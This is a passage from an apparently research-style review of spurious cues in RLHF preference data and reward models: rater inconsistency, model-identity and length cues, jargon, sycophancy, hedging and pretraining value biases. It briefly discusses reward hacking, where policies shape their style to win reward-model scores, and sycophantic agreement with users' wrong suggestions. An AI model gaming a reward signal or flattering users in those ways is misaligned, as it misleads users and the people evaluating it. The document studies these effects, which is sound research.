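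The study offers two explanations. By 2024 people may have learned to associate "delve" with AI, and forcing ChatGPT to use particular words may have made the abstracts worse, for example by putting "surpasses" in an abstract that isn't about anything being exceeded. The raters whose labels trained the early chatbots didn't associate such words with AI, so they could have reacted differently.

Journalists had also suggested that ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word might be more common. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* found no sign in the International Corpus of English that the word is more common there, but the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties of English, which is small for studying rare words.

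Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before and one from after training that included human feedback, continue thousands of medical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. They then had the trained version write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes and scored each abstract by adding up the percentage increases of its words. They discarded any that contained "delve" or other notorious words and, for 30 sets of notes, paired a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of about the same length.

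The participants, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, preferred the high-scoring abstract in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. That is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01), but it doesn't prove that the words caused the preference. The two abstracts in each pair were separate texts, not one text with a few words swapped, and there were only 30 pairs. The result would look much the same if the high-scoring abstract happened to be clearer in a few of them.

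A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.1 points. No rater would notice a gap this small, and an audit of a few hundred pairs would not detect it. Juzek and Ward hypothesize that training on many such choices turns this slight preference into a strong tendency in the model.

### Left or right

Raters may also be biased towards the response on the left or the one they read first. Both word studies randomized the sides to keep this bias from distorting the results, but neither was designed to measure it, and no other study here gives a figure for human raters.

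Raters' bias towards the left or right response does limited harm if each response's side is chosen at random. Suppose raters who can't decide click on the left response 60% of the time. With random sides, each kind of response will be on the left in about half of its pairs, so the habit makes the labels noisier without favouring any kind of text. But if the interface always puts the newer model's response on the left, the newer model will win 60% of those undecided pairs. A reward model that scores one response at a time has no information about position, so it would learn to score the newer model's style higher.

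### Raters with no opinion

Cues should matter most when the responses are similar in quality. Suppose the chance that a rater chooses one response over another is σ(d), where σ is the logistic function and d is the first response's advantage in quality, plus 0.4 if only that response uses bold type. If the two are equally good, the bold type raises the chance of choosing the bold one from 50% to σ(0.4), or about 60%. If the bold one is already better by 3 points, the chance rises only from 95.3% to 96.8%.

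Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no real preference to report. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and may give a different answer a few months later. These answers are called non-attitudes. People also form "constructed preferences" on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

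To look for these in AI data, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, in which people score responses on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person gave identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. In one case, the user wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same rater scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

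They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of measurement (such as not reading the response) and one as a real but unsettled opinion. In one case of a constructed preference, a rater scored a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on the rater's mood. They selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes is not an estimate for PRISM's ratings as a whole.

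Wording also affected ratings in a second dataset, PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore alarms, but 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing. Raters' scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

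Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also change some verdicts, because a few votes can decide a close case. But the inconsistent raters also tended to give lower harm scores, with the more consistent half scoring 13 points higher on average. The scale may partly explain this gap, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

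All of these are ratings of single items, and a pairwise choice may be easier. A rater who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still know which of two greetings is friendlier, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be a more direct task. Their data also don't show that raters without an opinion fall back on length or tone. This is plausible, and the reactor example suggests that surface wording can determine a judgment. A proper test would be to show people the same pair twice and check whether the choices that change are also the ones that follow the cues.

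Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone wouldn't explain raters' inconsistency, because the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and depends on the content and wording of the item. Inattention is still a serious problem in this kind of work. Juzek and Ward excluded 158 of their 400 participants for failing to follow an instruction hidden in the text. A preference dataset collected without such checks could include many inattentive raters.

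Another objection is that better statistics could handle the problem, for example by giving each rater their own noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four kinds of response need different treatment, and that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction. The second point is weaker, because a model can also include a term for each rater's leniency. The first is stronger, because a rater with no opinion and a rater with a firm but unusual one can leave the same single label, and no model can distinguish them unless someone asks them again. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting such raters would produce a better reward model.

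## Which cues come from how pairs are built and raters are recruited?

The builders of a preference dataset choose which language models write the responses, who writes the prompts and who rates the responses. Any of these choices can make a feature of the text correlate with the label, even if every rater is careful and has no bias toward length, lists or a confident tone.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for such cues in PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. Both datasets record facts about each user, and PRISM also records which of 21 models wrote each response.

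### Counterfactual memorisation

Their method measures how much a reward model's verdict on a pair depends on having trained on that pair:

1. They split each dataset's users into a training group and a held-out group in 25 different ways. Each user was in the training group 20 times and held out five times.
2. They trained a reward model on each of the 25 training groups.
3. For every pair, they took the probability that each reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. They averaged it over the 20 models that had trained on the pair, and separately over the five that had not.
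4. The first average minus the second is the pair's memorisation score.

If the averages for a pair are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.5, and the reward models can reproduce the rater's choice only after training on that pair. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.85, the score is 0.05, because training on other pairs was enough for the models to reproduce the choice. A low score can also mean that the models got the pair wrong both with and without training on it, so Verhoeven and colleagues analysed both averages as well as the score.

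They did this for 57,900 pairs in PRISM and 137,000 in Community Alignment. To find out which kinds of pair had high scores, they labelled each response automatically for 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' own records. They then trained a small neural network to predict the three numbers from these features, and used SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to measure how much each feature contributed. The network accounted for between a third and two thirds of the variation.

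The results are associations and do not prove that a feature caused a reward model's behaviour. AI models labelled many of the features, but the writer's identity and the facts about users came from the datasets' records. The reward models were small, with 1 billion parameters, though a reduced rerun on PRISM with 3 billion parameters ranked the groups of features in almost the same order. The models went through the training data three times, although accuracy on new pairs was best after one pass, and this probably makes memorisation look more common than it would be in practice.

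### Which model wrote the response

In PRISM, the writer of each response mattered most. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution, for the four largest groups.

| Features | Pair in training | Pair held out | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gap between the user's scores for the two responses | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
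| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The reward models never received the writer's name, so they could only have inferred it from the text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to do this with responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the writer of 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% by chance. For responses from four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell to 93.0% when they told these models to write one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they banned lists, bold type and other formatting. Balancing a dataset for length and formatting would therefore leave the writer recognisable.

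PRISM's users consistently preferred some models to others, and the reward models ranked the 21 models in much the same order. When a generally popular model lost a comparison, the reward models did much worse if they hadn't trained on the pair, but only moderately worse if they had. They seem to have learned which models usually won and memorised the exceptions. Length worked in a similar way, as the pairs with the highest memorisation scores often had a very brief winning response, sometimes a single word.

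It is only partly fair for Verhoeven and colleagues to call the writer's identity a dataset artifact, because better models write better answers and the 84 features don't include whether a response is correct. The writer's identity may be a proxy for qualities missing from the list. The evidence that reward models *memorise* this cue is also weaker than it looks in the table. On its own, the writer's identity explained 27% of the variation in the probability for training pairs and 12% for held-out pairs, but only 2% of the variation in the memorisation score.

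In PRISM, the model that wins the first turn of a conversation writes both responses in later turns, so about a third of the pairs compare two responses from the same model. The reward models fitted these pairs noticeably less well, even in training. We'd expect this if the reward models had been relying on which model wrote each response, but two responses from the same model are also more alike and harder to choose between.

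A comparison with human votes can show whether a reward model overrates a particular writer. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, used the Elo ratings that LMArena calculates from its votes. A model with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

They had reward models score different models' answers to 805 questions and compared the resulting win rates with P. The largest mismatch was for the small model Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO against GPT-4o mini. A widely used reward model from the Skywork series gave Gemma a win rate at least 32 percentage points higher than the votes implied.

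The models that Zhu and colleagues found to be overrated had all been trained on preference pairs (preference optimisation). They may have developed their style because reward models score it highly, in which case the mismatch reflects reward hacking more than a cue in the original data.

Developers can remove most of this cue by taking both responses from one model. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a classifier was only 50% to 60% accurate, close to guessing, at telling apart responses that a single model had produced with different sampling settings. Using two sizes of the same model is not enough, since a classifier could tell pairs of Qwen2.5 models apart 63% to 86% of the time.

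The drawback is that one model's responses may be too similar for raters to express much of a preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, tested this by keeping PRISM's prompts and changing only the responses. An AI judge chose the response that better fitted a given set of values, such as traditional ones, and the researchers fine-tuned models on its choices. With ordinary samples from one model, the fine-tuned models expressed those values hardly more than before. PRISM's original responses from 21 models did no better. When a single model had instructions to make its responses diverse, the fine-tuned models beat their starting point about 70% to 90% of the time. (The same judge chose the training labels and scored the results, which may flatter them.)

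Community Alignment's method may introduce its own cue. In the first turn, three of the four responses come from the diversity instruction and the fourth is the model's default answer. If raters choose the default more or less than a quarter of the time, a reward model can learn to recognise its style.

### When the stronger model always wins

Some developers build preference pairs without comparing the responses. They take one response from a strong model and one from a weak model, and mark the strong model's response as chosen. *DCRM* (2025), a study of how to measure the quality of preference pairs, calls this "different source with fixed preference". In Intel's well-known orca_dpo_pairs dataset, GPT-4 wrote every chosen response and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote every rejected one.

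As with the demonstration pairs that Sun and van der Schaar warn about, a reward model can get every label right by recognising the writer. If it gives GPT-4's style a bonus of g points, the loss on every pair is log(1 + e^(−g)), which is 0.007 when g is 5 and 0.00005 when g is 10. A larger bonus always lowers this loss, whereas a length cue that is right only 80% of the time has an optimal bonus. As the bonus grows, the model also learns less and less about anything else from the pairs, because the gradient on the scores is proportional to 1 − σ(g). That factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 when g reaches 5. The image dataset POVID, whose builders inserted errors to make the rejected answers, has much the same weakness.

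In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of building pairs for safety training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They built each set of pairs from the same 10,000 prompts, used it to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and sent each trained model 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that received a response GPT-4o rated as maximally harmful, averaged over the six models from the paper's figures.

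| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decided the label | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4o | From the model in training | The writer | 54 |
| From a larger open model | From the model in training | The writer | 55 |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | A reward model | 22 |
| Best from the model in training | Worst from the model in training | A reward model | 14 |
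| From the original dataset | From the original dataset | Human raters | 26 |

Models trained on the GPT-4o pairs and models trained on their own responses had average scores within a point of each other on general tests of knowledge and common sense, so these tests would not have revealed the problem.

Wang and colleagues think that DPO learned superficial differences between the writers. With the GPT-4o pairs, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. They looked for the cue in a similar set, which paired human-chosen responses with the model's own, but it wasn't length, stray formatting or relevance alone. The rate of harmful responses was 51% before any changes, 49% after they balanced length, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they matched the responses for relevance.

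The third row of the table complicates this explanation. Its responses also came from different models, but a reward model compared them, and most of the damage disappeared: the rate was 22%. In the first two rows, nothing checked that the stronger model's response was safer. If the weaker model had refused a harmful request and GPT-4o had answered part of it, the label was wrong. Bad labels and an easy cue may both have contributed to the damage. DPO is only indirect evidence about separate reward models, since it changes which responses the policy writes as well as how it ranks them.

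A strong writer can still be useful for DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses, and that making the two responses more different helps mostly because it improves the chosen one. A reward model learns to score text rather than write it, so it benefits less from good examples that are easy to recognise.

Mixing strong and weak writers also makes good qualities appear together, because a strong model tends to be both more truthful and better at following instructions. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested the effect with UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 models and where the correlation between the two qualities is 0.63. They calculated each label from the responses' existing ratings, with a weight of one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on following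 instructions. When they raised the correlation in the training data from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar new pairs fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the two qualities tended to conflict fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

### When the rater also writes the prompt

In PRISM, LMArena and most of Community Alignment, the person who judges the responses also wrote the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this can confound the labels, meaning that a third factor affects both the prompt and the choice. In their example, medical experts ask about specialised topics and also like answers full of medical terms. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to score jargon higher on specialised questions, although the preference for it came from the experts rather than the questions.

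Suppose, as a made-up example, that experts prefer the technical answer 80% of the time and other people 30% of the time, whatever the question. Also suppose that experts write 90% of the specialised questions and 10% of the everyday ones.

| Question | Share of raters choosing the technical answer, if people judge their own questions | If half the raters are experts for every question |
|---|---|---|
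| Specialised | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% | 55% |
| Everyday | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35% | 55% |

The difference between 75% and 35% comes entirely from who asked the question. More data of the same kind would only reinforce what the reward model has learned. A patient who asked a specialised question would get an answer written for a doctor.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a stronger version with HH-RLHF. That dataset's raters judged some conversations for helpfulness and others, in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, for harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, so that every pair had a label for each aim. They then varied how often the rater's aim matched the type of prompt, from half the time to always, and gave the reward models the relevant aim as an input.

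When the aim always matched the prompt in the training data, the reward models did well on new pairs of the same kind, but their accuracy on mismatched pairs was just under 55%. They had not learned which responses to risky-looking prompts a rater who cares about helpfulness would prefer, because the data contained no examples of such raters judging those prompts. This would matter for someone who asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix because they want to avoid mixing them. Accuracy on mismatched pairs improved as the training data included more of them.

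Having other people judge the responses breaks this link, but those people may misread what the prompt's writer wanted. The researchers behind *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, acknowledge this problem, since their contractors mostly judged responses to prompts that customers had written. Community Alignment offers a partial solution, with 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, so a difference between two raters on one of these prompts can't come from their having asked different questions.

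### Who the raters are

A few people can supply most of a dataset's labels. HH-RLHF has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 raters, and according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 28 of them gave most of the labels, an average of more than 3,000 each. Community Alignment has 3,603 raters, and the median rater made 67 comparisons.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, showed problems that can arise when a few people write most of a dataset's examples. They studied MultiNLI and two multiple-choice question sets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Telling a model who wrote each example raised its accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance. A model could also identify the most productive writers from their text, fairly reliably for the two question sets but poorly for MultiNLI.

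Geva and colleagues then tested models on writers who were absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Each test set had only about 40 to 130 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but accuracy dropped sharply on all five. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups of writers and rose for others. To check whether some people wrote harder questions, they moved a small share of a productive writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in both question-answering datasets, so the model had lacked examples of the writer's habits. In MultiNLI, which has 380 writers and far more examples, adding a writer's examples made almost no difference.

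Preference raters usually don't write the responses, so they leave fewer traces of this kind. To test whether their reward models depended on particular raters, the InstructGPT researchers split their roughly 40 contractors into five groups, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by new raters. Guessing would get 50%, so the reward models lost about an eighth of their advantage over chance with new raters.

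That is reassuring about individual quirks, but not about habits all the contractors shared, because the held-out group had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and used the same chat room to ask questions.

Partway through recruitment for Community Alignment, the organisers added a second wave to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that facts about the user contributed more than any other group of features to the results on held-out pairs. The reward models did especially badly on new pairs from users whose education had ended with secondary school or earlier. These users did not differ from the others in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them came from the second wave. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models inferred this trait from the users' prompts and choices and memorised it.

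The memorisation scores have other possible explanations. If the second wave had been less careful, its choices would have been unpredictable, but a reward model could still have memorised them, and the scores would have been just as high. Or these users may have had different tastes from the majority. They were only about 14% of users, and a reward model without information about who is judging will mostly learn the preferences of the other 86%. Education and recruitment wave are also almost impossible to separate, because only about 15 people with this level of education came from the first wave.

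Raters also differ in how they use a scale. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction, warns that pooling their scores produces a reward model for an average rater who may not resemble anybody. The problem affects PRISM, where users scored responses from 1 to 100. Verhoeven and colleagues trained their PRISM reward models to separate two responses further when the user's scores were further apart. But a 60-point gap may reflect a strong preference in one user but be routine for another who scores everything near 20 or 80. The reward model then learns more strongly from the second user's choices because of how that person uses the scale.

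## Do reward models learn these cues, and do they exaggerate them?

A cue in the labels does harm only if a reward model learns it. Accuracy on new pairs from the same source can't show whether the model has learned the cue. A more direct test is to change only one feature of a response and compare the model's scores for the two versions, which are called a counterfactual pair.

### Rewriting a response twice

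Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For length, GPT-4o answered a question and then rewrote its answer with the instruction to make it longer but change nothing else. Language models tend to change other things too when they rewrite a text, such as its grammar or tone. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o shorten the long version, and compared the long version with this new short one instead of the original. Both are rewrites, so the side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

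They used 100 short questions from LMArena for length, structure and jargon. For sycophancy, they used 100 questions that each contained an opinion ("Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"). Most of the 100 questions for vagueness came from a collection of research questions about language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

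Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. A high skew isn't a flaw if people have the same skew, but a model can match people's skew and still often disagree with them. For example, if people and a model each choose the flattering version in half the pairs, but never in the same ones, their skews are equal and the model's miscalibration is 100%.

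The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were based on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. On average, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Results varied widely between features. The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people did so about as often, and miscalibration was only about 13%. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, yet the two disagreed on 40.6% of the pairs.

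The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs (their skew), while people preferred it in only 20.9%. The models disagreed with people in more than 50% of pairs (their miscalibration). A model that picked the jargon version at random in 47.5% of pairs would disagree with people in 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209, or about 49%, of them, so the reward models predicted people's choices no better than random picks would. They didn't favor jargon, but they hadn't learned that people dislike it when it adds nothing.

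Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three commercial chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which response in each pair was better. These AI evaluators chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, and they also differed strongly from people on length and vagueness. Developers use such models as raters, so these leanings can enter preference labels directly. (All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may behave differently.)

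The human judgments are a weak standard for some features. After dropping ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote. Average agreement on length was 71.9%, so only about 16% of those votes were unanimous. Three raters tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, though these raters could also answer "Tie", which makes unanimity rarer. Even an excellent reward model would often disagree with such narrow majorities. The sample is also small. With about 90 usable pairs, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, but the gap between people and reward models on length is too wide to be chance.

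The votes on vagueness were more consistent, with about 57% unanimous, but the three judges were the study's own authors, because the questions required expertise. In the one printed example, the vague answer is also organized by labelled topics, while the specific one is in ordinary paragraphs. A reward model that prefers structure might choose the vague answer for that reason.

### From training labels to scores

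Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from Skywork, the public collection on which all four reward models were trained. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They argue that reward models turn slight imbalances like these into strong preferences that people don't share.

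The paper's main evidence is a pair of correlations on the rewritten responses. The researchers measured how much more of a feature one response had than the other and correlated this difference with which response was chosen. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the opposite signs matter more than the difference in size. People slightly disfavored these features while the reward models favored them, so on these pairs the models weren't exaggerating a human preference.

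The four reward models might still have been exaggerating a preference in their training labels. Most of those labels came from AI models, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call them human. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, give the sources of the collection's 81,973 pairs. ArmoRM, itself a reward model, labelled 59,539 pairs (73%), GPT-4 labelled 8,504 (10%) and people labelled 13,930 (17%). The four reward models were trained on a slightly smaller second version, but AI models must have labelled at least 80% of that version too.

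The 65.5% therefore mainly reflects ArmoRM's preference for structure, not people's. It may also reflect the subject matter, since half of the ArmoRM pairs are mathematics problems, where an answer set out in steps is often better. ArmoRM also often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter models, and Liu and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting 0.1 from the smaller model's scores.

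The imbalances also don't match the reward models' errors very well. Structure had the largest reported imbalance, but the reward models agreed with people most on that feature. The jargon response won 54.4% of the training pairs, but the reward models chose it only 47.5% of the time, so they didn't exaggerate that cue. For length and vagueness, the correlations in the training labels were close to those for people on the rewritten pairs, yet the reward models preferred both features much more than people did. Something other than a simple imbalance in the labels must have contributed.

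A high skew doesn't prove that a reward model has exaggerated a cue. To reproduce a 65.5% win rate for structured responses, a Bradley–Terry model must give them a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. If the responses in each pair differ only in structure, the model will always score the structured one higher. The skew is then 100%, even though the scores imply the same 65.5% win rate as the labels. Sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score amplifies the cue in the same way.

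### When length explained most of the reward

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an older study of length, gives a clearer example of a slight cue with a large effect. The researchers trained reward models on three datasets, then trained policies to earn high scores from those reward models. All the models had 7 billion parameters and came from Meta's first Llama series.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped the outputs by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward in each group before and after training. If a policy had only learned to write more, the reward within a group would not rise. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

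| Dataset | Source of preferences | Longer response chosen (%) | Correlation of length with reward | Reward gain due to length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7 | 0.72 | 98 |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6 | 0.55 | 47 |
| RLCD | Prompts that asked for good or bad responses | 63.1 | 0.67 | 73 |

WebGPT had the weakest length cue in its labels but the strongest correlation between length and reward, and the policy's average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens. (On Stack, the outputs were already close to the length limit, which may be why length explains less there.)

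A 55.7% win rate for the longer response justifies giving it a bonus of only about 0.23 points. But a small bonus can dominate a ranking when the scores are otherwise nearly equal, and the WebGPT reward model had probably learned little besides length, since it predicted just 61.5% of new choices correctly. The reward models' scores during training support this. They were nearly equal for the two responses in most training pairs. When they were far apart, the longer response usually had the higher score, including in most of the cases where that ranking was wrong.

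Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the untrained one 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the real reward models. The judges may have liked length themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight outputs from the untrained model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on drift discouraged repetition, so the policy's outputs had to become more descriptive to become longer.

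### Five newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from their training data, and some seem to have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Four were at or near the top of a public leaderboard, three from Skywork's second series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model based on the language model DeBERTa.

The length test used school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution and two correct ones, a concise version of about 171 words and a verbose version of about 477. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution equally often in both versions. DeBERTa did better when the correct solution was verbose, but several of the newer models did worse, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long right one. Padding by a small language model can introduce mistakes, which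 would justify some of the penalty. Still, the effect of length has clearly not kept the direction it had in 2023.

The other tests used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. In one, Fein and colleagues put the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

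They also added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would favour high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the others. The last column of the table shows how closely the preferred confidence level tracked whether the model could pick the correct answer (1 is perfect and 0 is no relation).

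For sycophancy, they kept only questions that a reward model had answered correctly and then added the user's own suggestion to the prompt.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agrees with a right suggestion (%) | Confidence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 | 0.18 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 | 0.35 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 | 0.07 |
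| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 | 0.27 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 | 0.00 |

Some of the agreement with wrong suggestions may be due to instability rather than deference to the user. Skywork's Llama model had answered all of these questions correctly, but when a user suggested the correct answer, it switched to a different one 10.7% of the time. DeBERTa was as likely to agree with a wrong suggestion as with a right one. The Allen Institute's model best fits the usual idea of sycophancy, because it accepted almost all of the right suggestions and more than half of the wrong ones.

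Moving the correct option between positions A and D in a list also changed the results by 2% to 28%. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option. This effect concerns order within the text being scored, unlike the left-or-right bias of raters.

The test for model style asked whether a reward model gives higher scores to text that a particular language model would be likely to write. For a language model m, Fein and colleagues calculated

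style score = s(m) − median of s over the other language models

where s is the average log-probability per byte that a language model gives to the response. Subtracting the median removes text that every language model finds likely. They calculated this for ten language models on 4,800 responses and correlated it with the rewards. The average size of the correlations was only 0.08 to 0.12, but for individual language models some reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. By their estimate, style at that strength accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how rewards rank the responses. Some of this may be quality, since a better language model will tend to find better answers more likely. But it fits the earlier evidence that reward models can learn which model wrote a response.

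### Rewards from a language model's own probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, but developers can also use the language model it produces to score responses. Compare the two kinds of reward:

explicit: r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

implicit: r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

In an explicit reward model, h(x, y) is the vector the network uses to represent the whole prompt and response, and u is a vector of weights. In an implicit reward model, π(y | x) is the probability the trained language model gives the response, and π₀ is the same probability before training. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit reward models depend more on the exact words than explicit ones do.

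Their argument follows what one training step does to a response outside the training data. If h is held fixed, the explicit reward of the new response changes in proportion to

h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

The wording of a response affects its reward only through the reward model's representation of it, which usually captures meaning. If the new response means much the same as the chosen one, its reward goes up even if the two share no words.

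Implicit rewards depend on probabilities, and the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one. If the chosen response begins with "Yes" and a paraphrase begins with "Absolutely", raising the probability of "Yes" takes probability away from the alternatives, including "Absolutely", so training can lower the reward of the paraphrase.

Razin and colleagues tested this with statements that a response could agree or disagree with. They wrote four responses that agreed and marked them as chosen, then four that disagreed and marked them as rejected. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were only about 2% accurate, far worse than guessing.

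The difference between explicit and implicit models was smaller with ordinary preference data. After training on UltraFeedback, explicit models were 75.2% accurate on new pairs, compared with 64.6% for implicit models, and 66.5% accurate on paraphrased or translated pairs, compared with 60.2%. But implicit models did better on mathematics and code, with 72.0% accuracy compared with 62.1%.

Razin and colleagues ruled out a popular alternative explanation, that implicit models have a harder task because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle in which the solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Implicit models identified the correct route 99.3% of the time but could not produce a single one.

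These experiments show a dependence on wording but don't show a preference for any particular cue. An implicit reward model would probably also be quicker to learn a favoured word or stock opening, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Biases from before preference training

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Some of its preferences may come from that stage rather than from raters.

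In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested reward models for such preferences by having them score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to a question. When the question was what the greatest thing ever is, in a single word, a reward model based on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. A reward model that the same developer trained on the same preference data, but based on Llama, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

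Ten leading reward models showed the same pattern across 54 such prompts. Those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively high, while those based on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying language models, including versions that had only been pretrained, had the same leanings in their word probabilities.

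Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. With Skywork's pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With another dataset, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap between Llama and Gemma but did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen.

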